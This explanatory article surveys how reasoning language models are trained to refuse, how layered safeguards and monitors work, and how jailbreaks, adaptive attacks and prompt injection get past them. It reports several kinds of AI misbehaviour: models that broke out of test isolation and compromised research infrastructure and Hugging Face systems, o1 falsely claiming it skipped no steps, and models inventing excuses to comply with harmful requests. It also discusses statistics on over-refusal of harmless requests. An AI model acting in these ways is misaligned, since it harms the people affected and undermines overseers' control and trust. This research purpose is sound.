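# Built-in safety filtering and jailbreak resistance in reasoning language models

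## Reasoning models, their safeguards and jailbreaks

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. These steps are its chain of thought, which the user may or may not see. Reasoning models help with school essays and software bugs, but the strongest could also help someone make a biological weapon or break into a bank's computers. Developers therefore train them to refuse dangerous requests and add filters and monitoring. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes its safety tests and often includes claims about how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are inputs designed to get a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent.

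### How a model learns to reason and to refuse

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought first, so its answer depends on that reasoning. If the model has already concluded in its chain of thought that a request is for a weapon, it is more likely to refuse.

Training happens in stages. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, illustrates them with InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that answered without a chain of thought. The developer first trains a network to predict the next piece of text across a huge, messy collection from the internet. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer then collects a much smaller set of prompts with good responses and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make similar responses more probable. In reinforcement learning,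 the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more probable. In NIST's example, the grader is also a model, trained on human comparisons between answers.

Developers train a reasoning model in similar steps, but the training shapes its chain of thought as well as its answer. The examples for supervised fine-tuning can include both, as in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which teaches models to reason about written safety rules. Reinforcement learning affects the chain of thought even when the grader scores only the answer, because reasoning steps that tend to lead to good scores also become more common. The model learns to refuse through this training, as it learns any other behaviour. Rewarding only solved problems gives it no particular reason to decline one, so developers have to deliberately include safety in the examples and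 the scoring.

### Two requests on their way through a service

In this example, two people write to the same chatbot. One wants help making a respiratory virus spread more easily between people. The other is a nurse who wants to know why a respiratory virus spreads more easily on some hospital wards than on others. The two messages use mostly the same words. The steps they go through here roughly follow those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied a model OpenAI released that September. Other services arrange the steps differently.

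The account check comes first. It is a system-level safeguard, which means it sits outside the model's weights. Most people get the standard treatment. Vetted life-science organisations can get more help with dual-use work, which could serve medicine or weapons, and the service can switch on a stricter refusal boundary where the risk looks high. OpenAI trained that boundary into the model, so a system-level check controls a model-level behaviour.

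The prompt filter comes next and is also system-level. It uses a classifier, a program that scores text and can trigger a block or a closer look. OpenAI's fast classifier only sorts by topic, so it flags both the nurse and the would-be weapon maker as asking about biology and passes both conversations to a slower, more careful model. Filters in other systems may judge whether the prompt itself is harmful and block it at this stage.

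The model-level safeguard is the refusal behaviour that training has put into the weights, and it operates in the chain of thought and the answer. The model should work out what the weapon maker wants the help for and then refuse. It may instead give a safe completion, which is an answer that helps as far as the safety rules allow. This could be a general explanation of why laboratories do such research under strict controls. The nurse should get an ordinary answer about ventilation and crowding.

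If the refusal fails and the model starts to write harmful help, the output filter, another system-level safeguard, can still catch it. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it writes. If the classifiers detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then either blocks the rest or lets it continue. The nurse might notice this short pause. The slower model that received the flagged conversations also compares each response with a list of threat types and blocks the high-risk ones.

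The last system-level step is monitoring what an account does over time. Someone who rephrases the same dangerous question twenty times may lose their account even if every attempt fails. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, who may restrict, suspend or ban them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also lists cruder tools, such as blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material.

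The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses the same division into model-level and system-level measures. The division matters a good deal for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. A user can run such a model without the developer's filters and, as NIST points out, can also retrain it to remove its refusals.

How much a second layer of safeguards helps depends on whether it fails on the same inputs as the first. If a model fails to refuse one attack in ten and a filter misses one in ten, one in a hundred gets through both when the failures are unrelated, but one in ten still does when the same attacks defeat both. NIST warns of this kind of correlated failure, and OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce it. Separate training is sensible, but it does not establish how independent the two layers are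 against a determined attacker.

### Jailbreaks and their neighbours

A jailbreak comes from the system's own user. NIST classes it as a "direct prompting attack" that aims to get around restrictions on a model's output. Some jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain without being redesigned for each. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the safeguards lead at the UK AI Security Institute, contrasts getting a one-off toxic remark from a model with using a universal jailbreak to carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges.

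Universal jailbreaks get most of the attention in biology. OpenAI assumes that a novice trying to make a known pathogen would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it worries less about a single response that slips past one layer. The assumption seems reasonable for a project that takes months in a laboratory, but not for harms that need only one good answer. OpenAI also concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and aims only to make them slow and laborious to find.

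Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although it can involve the same tricks. A third party plants hostile text in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for an innocent user. The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST notes that the user is often the victim. The planted text may contain a request that looks ordinary, such as forwarding a message, so training a model to refuse weapons questions does little to prevent these attacks.

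The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" are used inconsistently. The software developer Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy wrongly classified jailbreaking as prompt injection. OpenAI calls a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions "direct" prompt injection, and uses "indirect" for text planted by others. Anyone comparing published scores therefore has to check who wrote the hostile text. OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a set of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, against 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at indirect injection works, so they are of very little use for judging resistance to jailbreaks.

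Models also sometimes do harm that nobody asked for. During internal tests of hacking ability, with safeguards reduced, OpenAI's models broke through the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents had no instruction to target Hugging Face, so there was no request to attack it that a better-trained model could have refused. To address this problem, OpenAI runs a separate monitor over Astra's chain of thought and actions. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but sometimes only after a harmful action has happened.

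### Harmful help and over-refusal

A safeguard can fail by allowing a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) attributes many over-refusals to safety-related keywords that make a harmless request look risky, and notes that jailbreak detectors face the same tension between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones.

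A safety filter uses a classifier to score how harmful each message looks, and it blocks messages that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. The scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap, because people ask innocent questions in alarming words and dangerous questions in bland ones. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. Trained refusals have no single threshold to adjust, but training on more examples of refusal can similarly make a model refuse more harmful and harmless requests.

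Because most requests are harmless, even a low rate of over-refusal blocks many of them. If one request in ten thousand were harmful, a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests would block about a hundred of them for every harmful request it could catch.

OpenAI's biology tests show the trade-off across three models. They cover the model's own responses, without the filters, and a perfect score is 1.

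| What the test scores | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to severe requests | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Safe responses to dual-use requests | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| No over-refusal of benign requests | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.5 Thinking but was slightly less safe on dangerous ones. Compared with Sol, GPT-6 Astra almost eliminated the shortfall on severe requests, but its shortfall on benign requests doubled, from 0.011 to 0.022. Astra still scored better than GPT-5.5 Thinking on every row, so the trade-off is a tendency that better training can partly overcome. On these tests, Astra is a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.5 Thinking, meaning that it improves on one goal without hurting another, but it is not a Pareto improvement over Sol.

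A test with safeguards in place had similar results. SecureBio, an independent evaluator that specialises in biological risk, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. A score for refusing harmful requests means little without a score for allowing harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests. OpenAI cautions that some of the high jailbreak-resistance scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may come from a broader tendency to refuse.

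The text of a request sometimes doesn't show whether it is legitimate, since a security engineer and a criminal may ask for the same demonstration of a software flaw. The account check can help in these cases. Under a programme for vetted defenders, Astra completed 92% of the test tasks that called for such demonstrations, compared with 2.4% under standard access. Vetting avoids part of the trade-off, but the safeguard then depends on how well the company vets people and how well those people protect their accounts.

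### Ability, refusal and resistance

Three questions about a model are separate: whether it can do something dangerous, whether it refuses a direct request to do it, and whether that refusal withstands jailbreak attempts. Readers easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

A model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical laboratory knowledge that someone making a biological threat would need. Astra scored 63.33%, well below OpenAI's expert threshold of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. Counting every refusal or partial answer as a success raises the score to 90.00%, which OpenAI treats as a cautious upper bound. For some of its most advanced biology tests, OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version of a model, which will answer dangerous questions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*,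 which sets its rules for release, also assesses how capable a model is separately from whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

A model that responds safely to most harmful requests can still fail against most jailbreaks. In the table above, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 for safe responses to severe biology requests, a set that mixed real user traffic with synthetic prompts and some from red teaming, in which testers try to make safeguards fail. But Sol refused only 10.3% of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that OpenAI tested in the same domain. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol, because OpenAI had used attacker models to generate those prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models. Astra refused 98.2% of the same prompts, half of which came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data.

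Even that test is static, meaning its prompts are written in advance. Real attackers adapt and can try again. A model that resists 98% of independent attempts would resist fifty in a row only about 36% of the time. OpenAI also runs adaptive attacks over several turns, in which the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt the attacker is allowed.

Davies reports that models' scores on capability benchmarks correlate only weakly with their resistance to jailbreaks. The R² is 0.097, so differences in capability account for about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

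The answers to all of these questions depend on which safeguards are running. OpenAI's jailbreak scores above are for the model alone, and its production filters should make a successful attack harder. To separate the effects of the different safeguards, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared three versions of a single model: one with no biological safeguards, one with only the system-level classifiers switched off, and one with the full protection customers would get.

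## OpenAI's training of models to reason about safety rules

When its filters are off, a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends on how its developer trained it to refuse. In December 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a training method called deliberative alignment. It teaches a reasoning model the text of the developer's safety specification, which contains written rules on what to answer, limit or refuse, and trains the model to reason about those rules before it answers. OpenAI used the method on its o-series reasoning models, including o1 and o3.

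Guan and colleagues attributed many earlier failures to two features of safety training. Models had to answer immediately, without time to work through hard cases, and they had to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples. In OpenAI's account, methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI use written principles only to label training examples, so the model learns from the labels and not from the text of the principles.

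### From written rules to trained behaviour

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful without using any safety data. It collects prompts and sorts them into categories, such as privacy or illicit behaviour. For each prompt, it puts the rules for that category in the system prompt, which is text that the model reads before the user's message. The model then writes a chain of thought, in which it can cite and apply the rules, and an answer.

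A second model, the judge, also has the rules. It scores the examples, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. No person writes or labels the answers. Guan and colleagues argue that doing without human labels will matter more as models become more capable, because fewer people will be qualified to label the answers. *LLMs之o3*, a Chinese commentary on the paper, reprints their argument in English. However, the judge's mistakes can pass straight into the training data. OpenAI still uses human experts to evaluate the result.

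OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts, so each example contains only the user's request, a chain of thought that refers to the rules, and the answer. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to produce the same reasoning without seeing the rules, so it has to learn their content. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) points out that including the rules in every conversation instead makes prompts long and slow to process, and that the model may still miss the relevant rule. In deployment, the category of a request also isn't known in advance, so each prompt would need the rules for every category.

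After fine-tuning has taught the model how to reason about the rules, reinforcement learning rewards it for its final answers. The model answers more safety prompts without being shown the rules, and the judge scores how well its answers follow them. The judge does not see the chain of thought at this stage. If it did, and penalised suspicious reasoning, the model could raise its score by writing innocent-looking reasoning and then giving the same answer, which would make the chain of thought less useful for spotting bad intentions.

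Halstead and Westover, in a blog post on deception in OpenAI's models, argue that hiding the chain of thought from the judge may reward convincing lies, because the judge can't tell when a model lies about how it reached an answer. They asked models to do a long calculation by hand and then report whether they had skipped any steps. They compared o1 with o1-preview, an earlier version that they say OpenAI trained without the reinforcement learning stage. They ran each model about 30 times on each of five prompts, and o1 made more false claims on every prompt, including 26 against 12 on one. This is weak evidence, because the two models may differ in other ways and the post's overall percentages don't match its own table. The argument still seems sound, and it applies to any training that scores only the answers.

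### One borderline request

OpenAI published an example in which a user asks o1 for an untraceable way to take payments for an adult website, so that the police can't find them. The user disguises the request with a simple code and adds instructions meant to make the model comply.

Suppose the training prompts had included a request like this without the disguise. It would count as illicit behaviour, so OpenAI would give the helpful model its rules against helping with wrongdoing. A good chain of thought would distinguish the website, which may be legal, from the wish to hide from the police. The judge should give a high score to an example that made this distinction and refused, and a low score to one that explained how to hide the money. OpenAI would then remove the rules from the good example and train the model on it. During reinforcement learning, the model would again score well for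 refusing and badly for helping, whatever it wrote in its chain of thought.

The o1 chain of thought that OpenAI published follows this pattern. The model decodes the message and reasons that running such a site might not be illegal, but concludes that the user wants help evading the police. It also identifies the encoding as a trick, and refuses in one sentence. OpenAI chose this example to illustrate the method, so it does not show how often the method works.

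### Results for o1

Guan and colleagues compared o1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a chain of thought, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They measured jailbreak resistance with StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful requests and known jailbreaks, and counted only the worst tenth of a model's responses to each request. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can look dangerous. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program.

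None of the comparison models matched o1 on both tests. OpenAI describes the result as a Pareto improvement because o1 helped with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. It also reports that o1 got top scores on many of OpenAI's hardest safety tests and performed well in situations unlike those in its training.

However, StrongREJECT is a static test. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi noted that its jailbreaks essentially targeted models without this training, and expected new ones that target o1's chain of thought. thezvi thought the method worked well against everyday misuse but warned against relying on it beyond that. A model trained to follow rules carefully is only as safe as those rules, and the training does not address a model that has goals of its own.

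The comparison with GPT-4o also can't separate the effect of the safety training from the effect of reasoning in general. Ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, are more useful for this, and Guan and colleagues ran them on the two training stages. They concluded that fine-tuning on worked reasoning gives the model a strong starting point and reinforcement learning then refines how it reasons about safety.

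### Whether more thinking time helps

If reasoning about the rules makes a model safer, more reasoning might make it even safer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, letting o1-preview and o1-mini spend more computation on their chains of thought without training them against the attacks. The usual defence, adversarial training, requires developers to guess which attacks people will use, so a defence that doesn't would be valuable.

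More thinking time helped most clearly on tasks with one right answer. In some of these, the model had to solve a maths problem while ignoring a marked passage, which the attacker used to try to make it give a particular wrong answer. When the attacker filled the passage with misleading examples, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as thinking time grew. It sometimes rose first, probably because a model with very little time couldn't follow the pattern in the examples either. More thinking also reduced the success rate of instructions planted in web pages to zero in most settings, though this is prompt injection rather than jailbreaking.

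More thinking time raised scores almost steadily on a version of StrongREJECT with 60 harmful requests and 35 known jailbreaks. But in an adaptive attack, another model had up to 25 attempts at each request and learned from its failures. This attacker consistently succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model thought.

Zaremba and colleagues blame the scoring for this more than the models. The attacker's requests often looked harmless, and the target model gave information that OpenAI's rules allowed, but the StrongREJECT grader still counted it as help with the original harmful request. This reasonably defends the model's rule-following, but an attacker who gets useful information has succeeded even if the rules allowed it. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the safety specification to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law to an unusual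 case, but it doesn't close loopholes in the law.

They also had 40 human red-teamers attack o1-preview at five levels of thinking time, without telling them which level they faced. The red-teamers continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| | Level 1 (least thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most thinking) |
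|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of 80 prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level took about twice as many attempts as the lowest, but levels 2 to 4 hardly differed. Anyone willing to make 11 attempts would probably make 23, so the extra attempts matter mostly if account monitoring stops the attacker before they succeed.

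Longer reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that tries to make a model think less, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. Developers can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

Two later papers narrowed the claim. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models can also become more robust when they reason for longer. But when the reasoning steps were accessible, longer reasoning made the models less robust, presumably because it created more opportunities for error. This is a concern for open-weight models, whose users can read every step. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that it helps more the more closely attacks resemble the model's training data. These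 results suggest that longer reasoning can add to good safety training but can't replace it.

### Safe completions and dual-use questions

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed how it trained its models to respond to requests that its rules handled badly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains the problem with two versions of a question about igniting fireworks from a distance. Both ask for the same technical details, but one sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutral version in full and flatly refused the other.

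The inconsistency arose because refusal training taught o3 to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. This works for an openly malicious request but not for a dual-use one, where the same words could come from a fireworks technician or a bomb maker. In biology, the people writing the rules had to choose between refusing almost every question about a subject such as virology and risking some dangerous answers.

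Safe-completion training judges the response instead. Under OpenAI's revised rules on illicit behaviour, the main question is whether an answer would make harm materially easier to carry out. For example, a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions. The model should still refuse when a user makes harmful intent obvious, such as by announcing a plan to blow up a building, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

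The training builds on deliberative alignment. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples now show three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one score measures safety, *s*, and another measures helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A response can count as helpful either because it does what the user asked or because it offers useful alternatives and a clear explanation. The reward is helpfulness (*h*) multiplied by safety (*s*), so with invented scores, a detailed but clearly dangerous answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0 gets a reward of 0. A curt refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets 0.1, while a safe overview with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 gets 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. But a more detailed answer with a minor violation, at *h*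 = 0.9 and *s* = 0.7, would get 0.63, more than the safe overview. The formula strongly discourages serious violations, but an answer with a small violation can still get a higher reward if it is more helpful.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This comparison is more realistic but less informative about the method, because those models differ in many other ways. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, took four responses to each, and had a reasoning model grade the responses.

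In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use prompts and left it about as safe on benign and malicious ones. The model did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

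Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled experiment. The score covers only safe responses, with a flat refusal earning 1 point, general safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3. Much of the gain could therefore come from refusals that add advice or alternatives.

The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The controlled models were equally safe on these prompts, but the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

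Because OpenAI's own models did this grading, Yuan and colleagues also hired people, who didn't see OpenAI's rules, to compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled experiment, these reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%; the rest were ties. When comparing GPT-5 Thinking with o3, they judged 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and less helpful in 32%.

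These are good results for ordinary use, but they don't test jailbreak resistance. The prompts came from normal ChatGPT traffic rather than from attackers who adapt. The graders also scored each response separately, so they couldn't tell whether several individually safe answers would add up to something dangerous.

### Whether cases teach better than long rules

OpenAI tested deliberative alignment on its own models, which outsiders can't retrain. In 2026, researchers elsewhere tried versions of it on much smaller open models. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether long, detailed rules are the best thing to teach a model. In their example, an instructor sets up a simple website for students to attack as classwork. A model with a rule against writing cyberattacks would probably refuse to help, while one that had seen similar cases might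 notice that the target was harmless.

They tested this on a non-reasoning model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and a reasoning model, Deepthought-8B. Following OpenAI's method, they used GPT-4o to sort harmful requests from a public dataset into 12 categories and to filter the generated reasoning, which left 500 training examples. They then compared three kinds of fine-tuning: refusals without reasoning, reasoning about detailed rules, and reasoning about a short rule with example cases.

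The table gives attack success rates, the share of harmful StrongREJECT requests that each model complied with under attack. PAIR and PAP are published jailbreak methods.

| Safety training | LLaMA, PAIR | LLaMA, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Flat refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
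| Short rule with cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Cases beat detailed rules in every column, though the difference for Deepthought under PAIR was tiny. Flat refusals did better than both in three of the four columns, but models that learned only to refuse also turned away many harmless XSTest questions. The argument for teaching these models to reason about safety is therefore that it gives a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions.

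Jin and colleagues also tried putting the rules in the prompt without training. Detailed rules raised LLaMA-3-8B's attack success rate under PAIR from 44.4% to 78.3%, but lowered Deepthought's from 84.0% to 55.8%. Detailed rules also made every model less helpful with harmless requests. Jin and colleagues suggest that long rules draw a model's attention to the dangers they list, so it overlooks others and reacts to alarming words in innocent questions. Against PAIR, detailed rules in the prompt protected Deepthought much better than fine-tuning on reasoning about such rules, but slightly less well than fine-tuning on flat refusals. Deepthought's ability to reason may have helped it use the rules in the prompt.

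Their final method, CADA, uses reinforcement learning instead of a fixed set of examples. Given a short rule and relevant cases, the model writes its own reasoning about harmful requests and earns a reward for refusing and for reasoning well. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limits the damage to its helpfulness. Jin and colleagues report that CADA improves resistance to attacks and reduces over-refusal while preserving performance on general tests of maths and knowledge. Unlike OpenAI's method, CADA rewards the reasoning itself, so the model may learn to write reasoning that merely looks good.

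This evidence does not establish that OpenAI should replace its rules with cases. A model with 8 billion parameters may apply a long rulebook less reliably than a much larger model would, and 500 examples is a small training set. Deliberative alignment already trains models on worked reasoning about particular requests, so the rule-based and case-based approaches are more similar than the contrast between statutes and precedents suggests.

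### Unsafe behaviour that survives the training

Pathmanathan and Huang studied what remains of a model's old behaviour after deliberative alignment. They used reasoning models as teachers to write safety reasoning, then trained student models, which had no reasoning training, to imitate it. They combined seven teachers, mostly versions of DeepSeek-R1, with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The prompts came from STAR-41K, a dataset described in *STAR-1* (2025). The dataset sorts 41,000 instructions into eight safety categories and pairs them with rules based on the policies of leading AI companies.

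Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but didn't reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers also greatly reduced their students' general ability. When the smallest teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained the largest student, the student's scores on general tests fell by 48% to 57%.

The trained student models were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request and found that, in many cases where the first response was unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. This suggests the models had learned something about the right answer, but users can still get an unsafe response by asking again. If a model responds safely five times in eight and each attempt is independent, a user who tries three times has about a 76% chance of getting at least one unsafe response.

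To find out where the unsafe responses came from, they compared each trained student with its base model, the same model before safety training. They first measured how differently the two models predicted each piece of text in a response. The predictions were more alike for unsafe responses than for safe ones. The difference was clearer in the models' internal activations. Pathmanathan and Huang took the vector of activations at the end of each response from both models and calculated the cosine similarity, which is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions:

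similarity = (*h*<sub>trained</sub> · *h*<sub>base</sub>) / (‖*h*<sub>trained</sub>‖ ‖*h*<sub>base</sub>‖)

Unsafe responses tended to have higher similarity. This suggests that the student falls back on its old behaviour when it fails, although a correlation doesn't prove that the old behaviour causes the failure.

They then used the pattern as a defence. The student writes eight responses, and the system chooses the one whose activations are least similar to the base model's. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe response. Averaged over all teacher-student pairs, the defence reduced it by 28.2% on the DAN benchmark, 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT. After reinforcement learning, the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%, so that stage hadn't removed the problem either. Choosing the student's most confident response instead raised attack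 success by 46% to 87%.

The defence requires eight responses instead of one. After fine-tuning, it also reduced scores by 7.6% on a maths test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test, more than the "minimal loss" that Pathmanathan and Huang describe. They used the same classifier, Llama Guard, to filter the training examples, provide the reward and judge the results, so any systematic errors it makes would affect all three.

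It is also unclear how much of this applies to OpenAI's models. Pathmanathan and Huang taught small models to imitate the reasoning of other models, whereas OpenAI trains a strong reasoning model on its own reasoning. Less of the old behaviour may survive that training. But OpenAI's starting model has had no safety training, so any old behaviour that did survive would be that of a model trained only to help.

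## Reasoning training that weakens refusals

OpenAI trains its reasoning models to apply safety rules, but developers of open-weight models often train only for skill at maths, science or code. When they start from a chat model that already refuses dangerous requests, the resulting reasoning model can be far more likely to comply than the chat model was.

### Models that talk themselves into complying

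In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, to nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models included Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, two models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model, and the s1.1 series, which researchers made by fine-tuning Qwen chat models on only 1,000 worked problems. The reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of the requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the models they were trained from.

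GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful, even for a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. The percentages therefore overstate how often the models gave a usable plan. But the same threshold applied to the starting models, so it can't explain the increase.

In one example, a user asks how to steal customers' card details from a shop. The model recognises the problem, then assumes that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences, and answers. Nothing in the request suggests this. In other chains of thought, the model assumes that the request is hypothetical, educational or for a story, or speculates that the law might allow an exception. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model makes up the kind of excuse that a jailbreaker would normally supply. It accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending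 on the model.

The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked directly whether each StrongREJECT request was safe, the models correctly answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. The models also don't seem to have copied their excuses from the training data. Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 data for typical phrases, such as "maybe the user", and found none.

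Yong and Bach compared the internal activations of s1.1-7B with those of the Qwen model it came from. They identified one activation pattern associated with complying and another associated with perceiving a request as harmful. At the end of a harmful request, before any reasoning, Qwen's activations pointed strongly away from compliance and s1.1-7B's pointed towards it. Self-jailbreaking sentences then pushed s1.1-7B further in that direction. In 102 cases they checked by hand, such a sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived harmfulness score by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, the scores barely changed.

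Artificially strengthening the perception of harm after an excuse also restored refusals. This is good evidence that the excuses affect what s1.1-7B does, though the detailed analysis covers only that model. The model already tended towards compliance before it began to reason, so the excuses may also be partly a result of that tendency.

Yong and Bach repaired s1.1-7B's refusals by retraining it on its original 1,000 problems plus 50 random examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies. Harmful answers to StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of reasoning ability. The repaired model resisted jailbreaks less well than plain requests, giving harmful answers to 14.3% to 16.8% of requests under three published jailbreak methods and to 19.7% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial requests. More of the same data helped little.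 A Llama model complied with 24.6% of WildJailbreak prompts after training on 50 examples and 21.4% after training on all 1,000. Yong and Bach conclude that the safety examples need to include adversarial requests as well as plain ones.

About 37% of the repaired model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking, but the model refused. The main evaluation tested reasoning and responses to harmful requests but not over-refusal, so some of the gain may come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

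### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, looked for the point in the chain of thought at which a model gives up on refusing. They used a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict something about a model, such as whether it will refuse, from the model's internal activations. Their probe takes the activations *h* at one position in the text and calculates a refusal score between 0 and 1:

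refusal score = σ(*W* · *h* + *b*)

Training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*, and the function σ turns the result into a probability. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on 256 examples of refusals and ordinary answers, and it classified more than 95% of new examples correctly. They then applied it at each position from the start of the prompt to the end of the chain of thought.

In models with poor safety records, the refusal score rose as the model read and reasoned about a harmful request, levelling off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, where the model closes its chain of thought and prepares to answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer reasoning models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff. Cutting the chain of thought short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

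The probe's training examples leave some doubt about what the plateau means. The refusals were responses to harmful requests and the ordinary answers came from general chat, so the two groups differed in topic as well as in whether the model refused. A high score in the middle of the chain of thought may therefore mean that the model recognises harm, even if it has no settled tendency to refuse.

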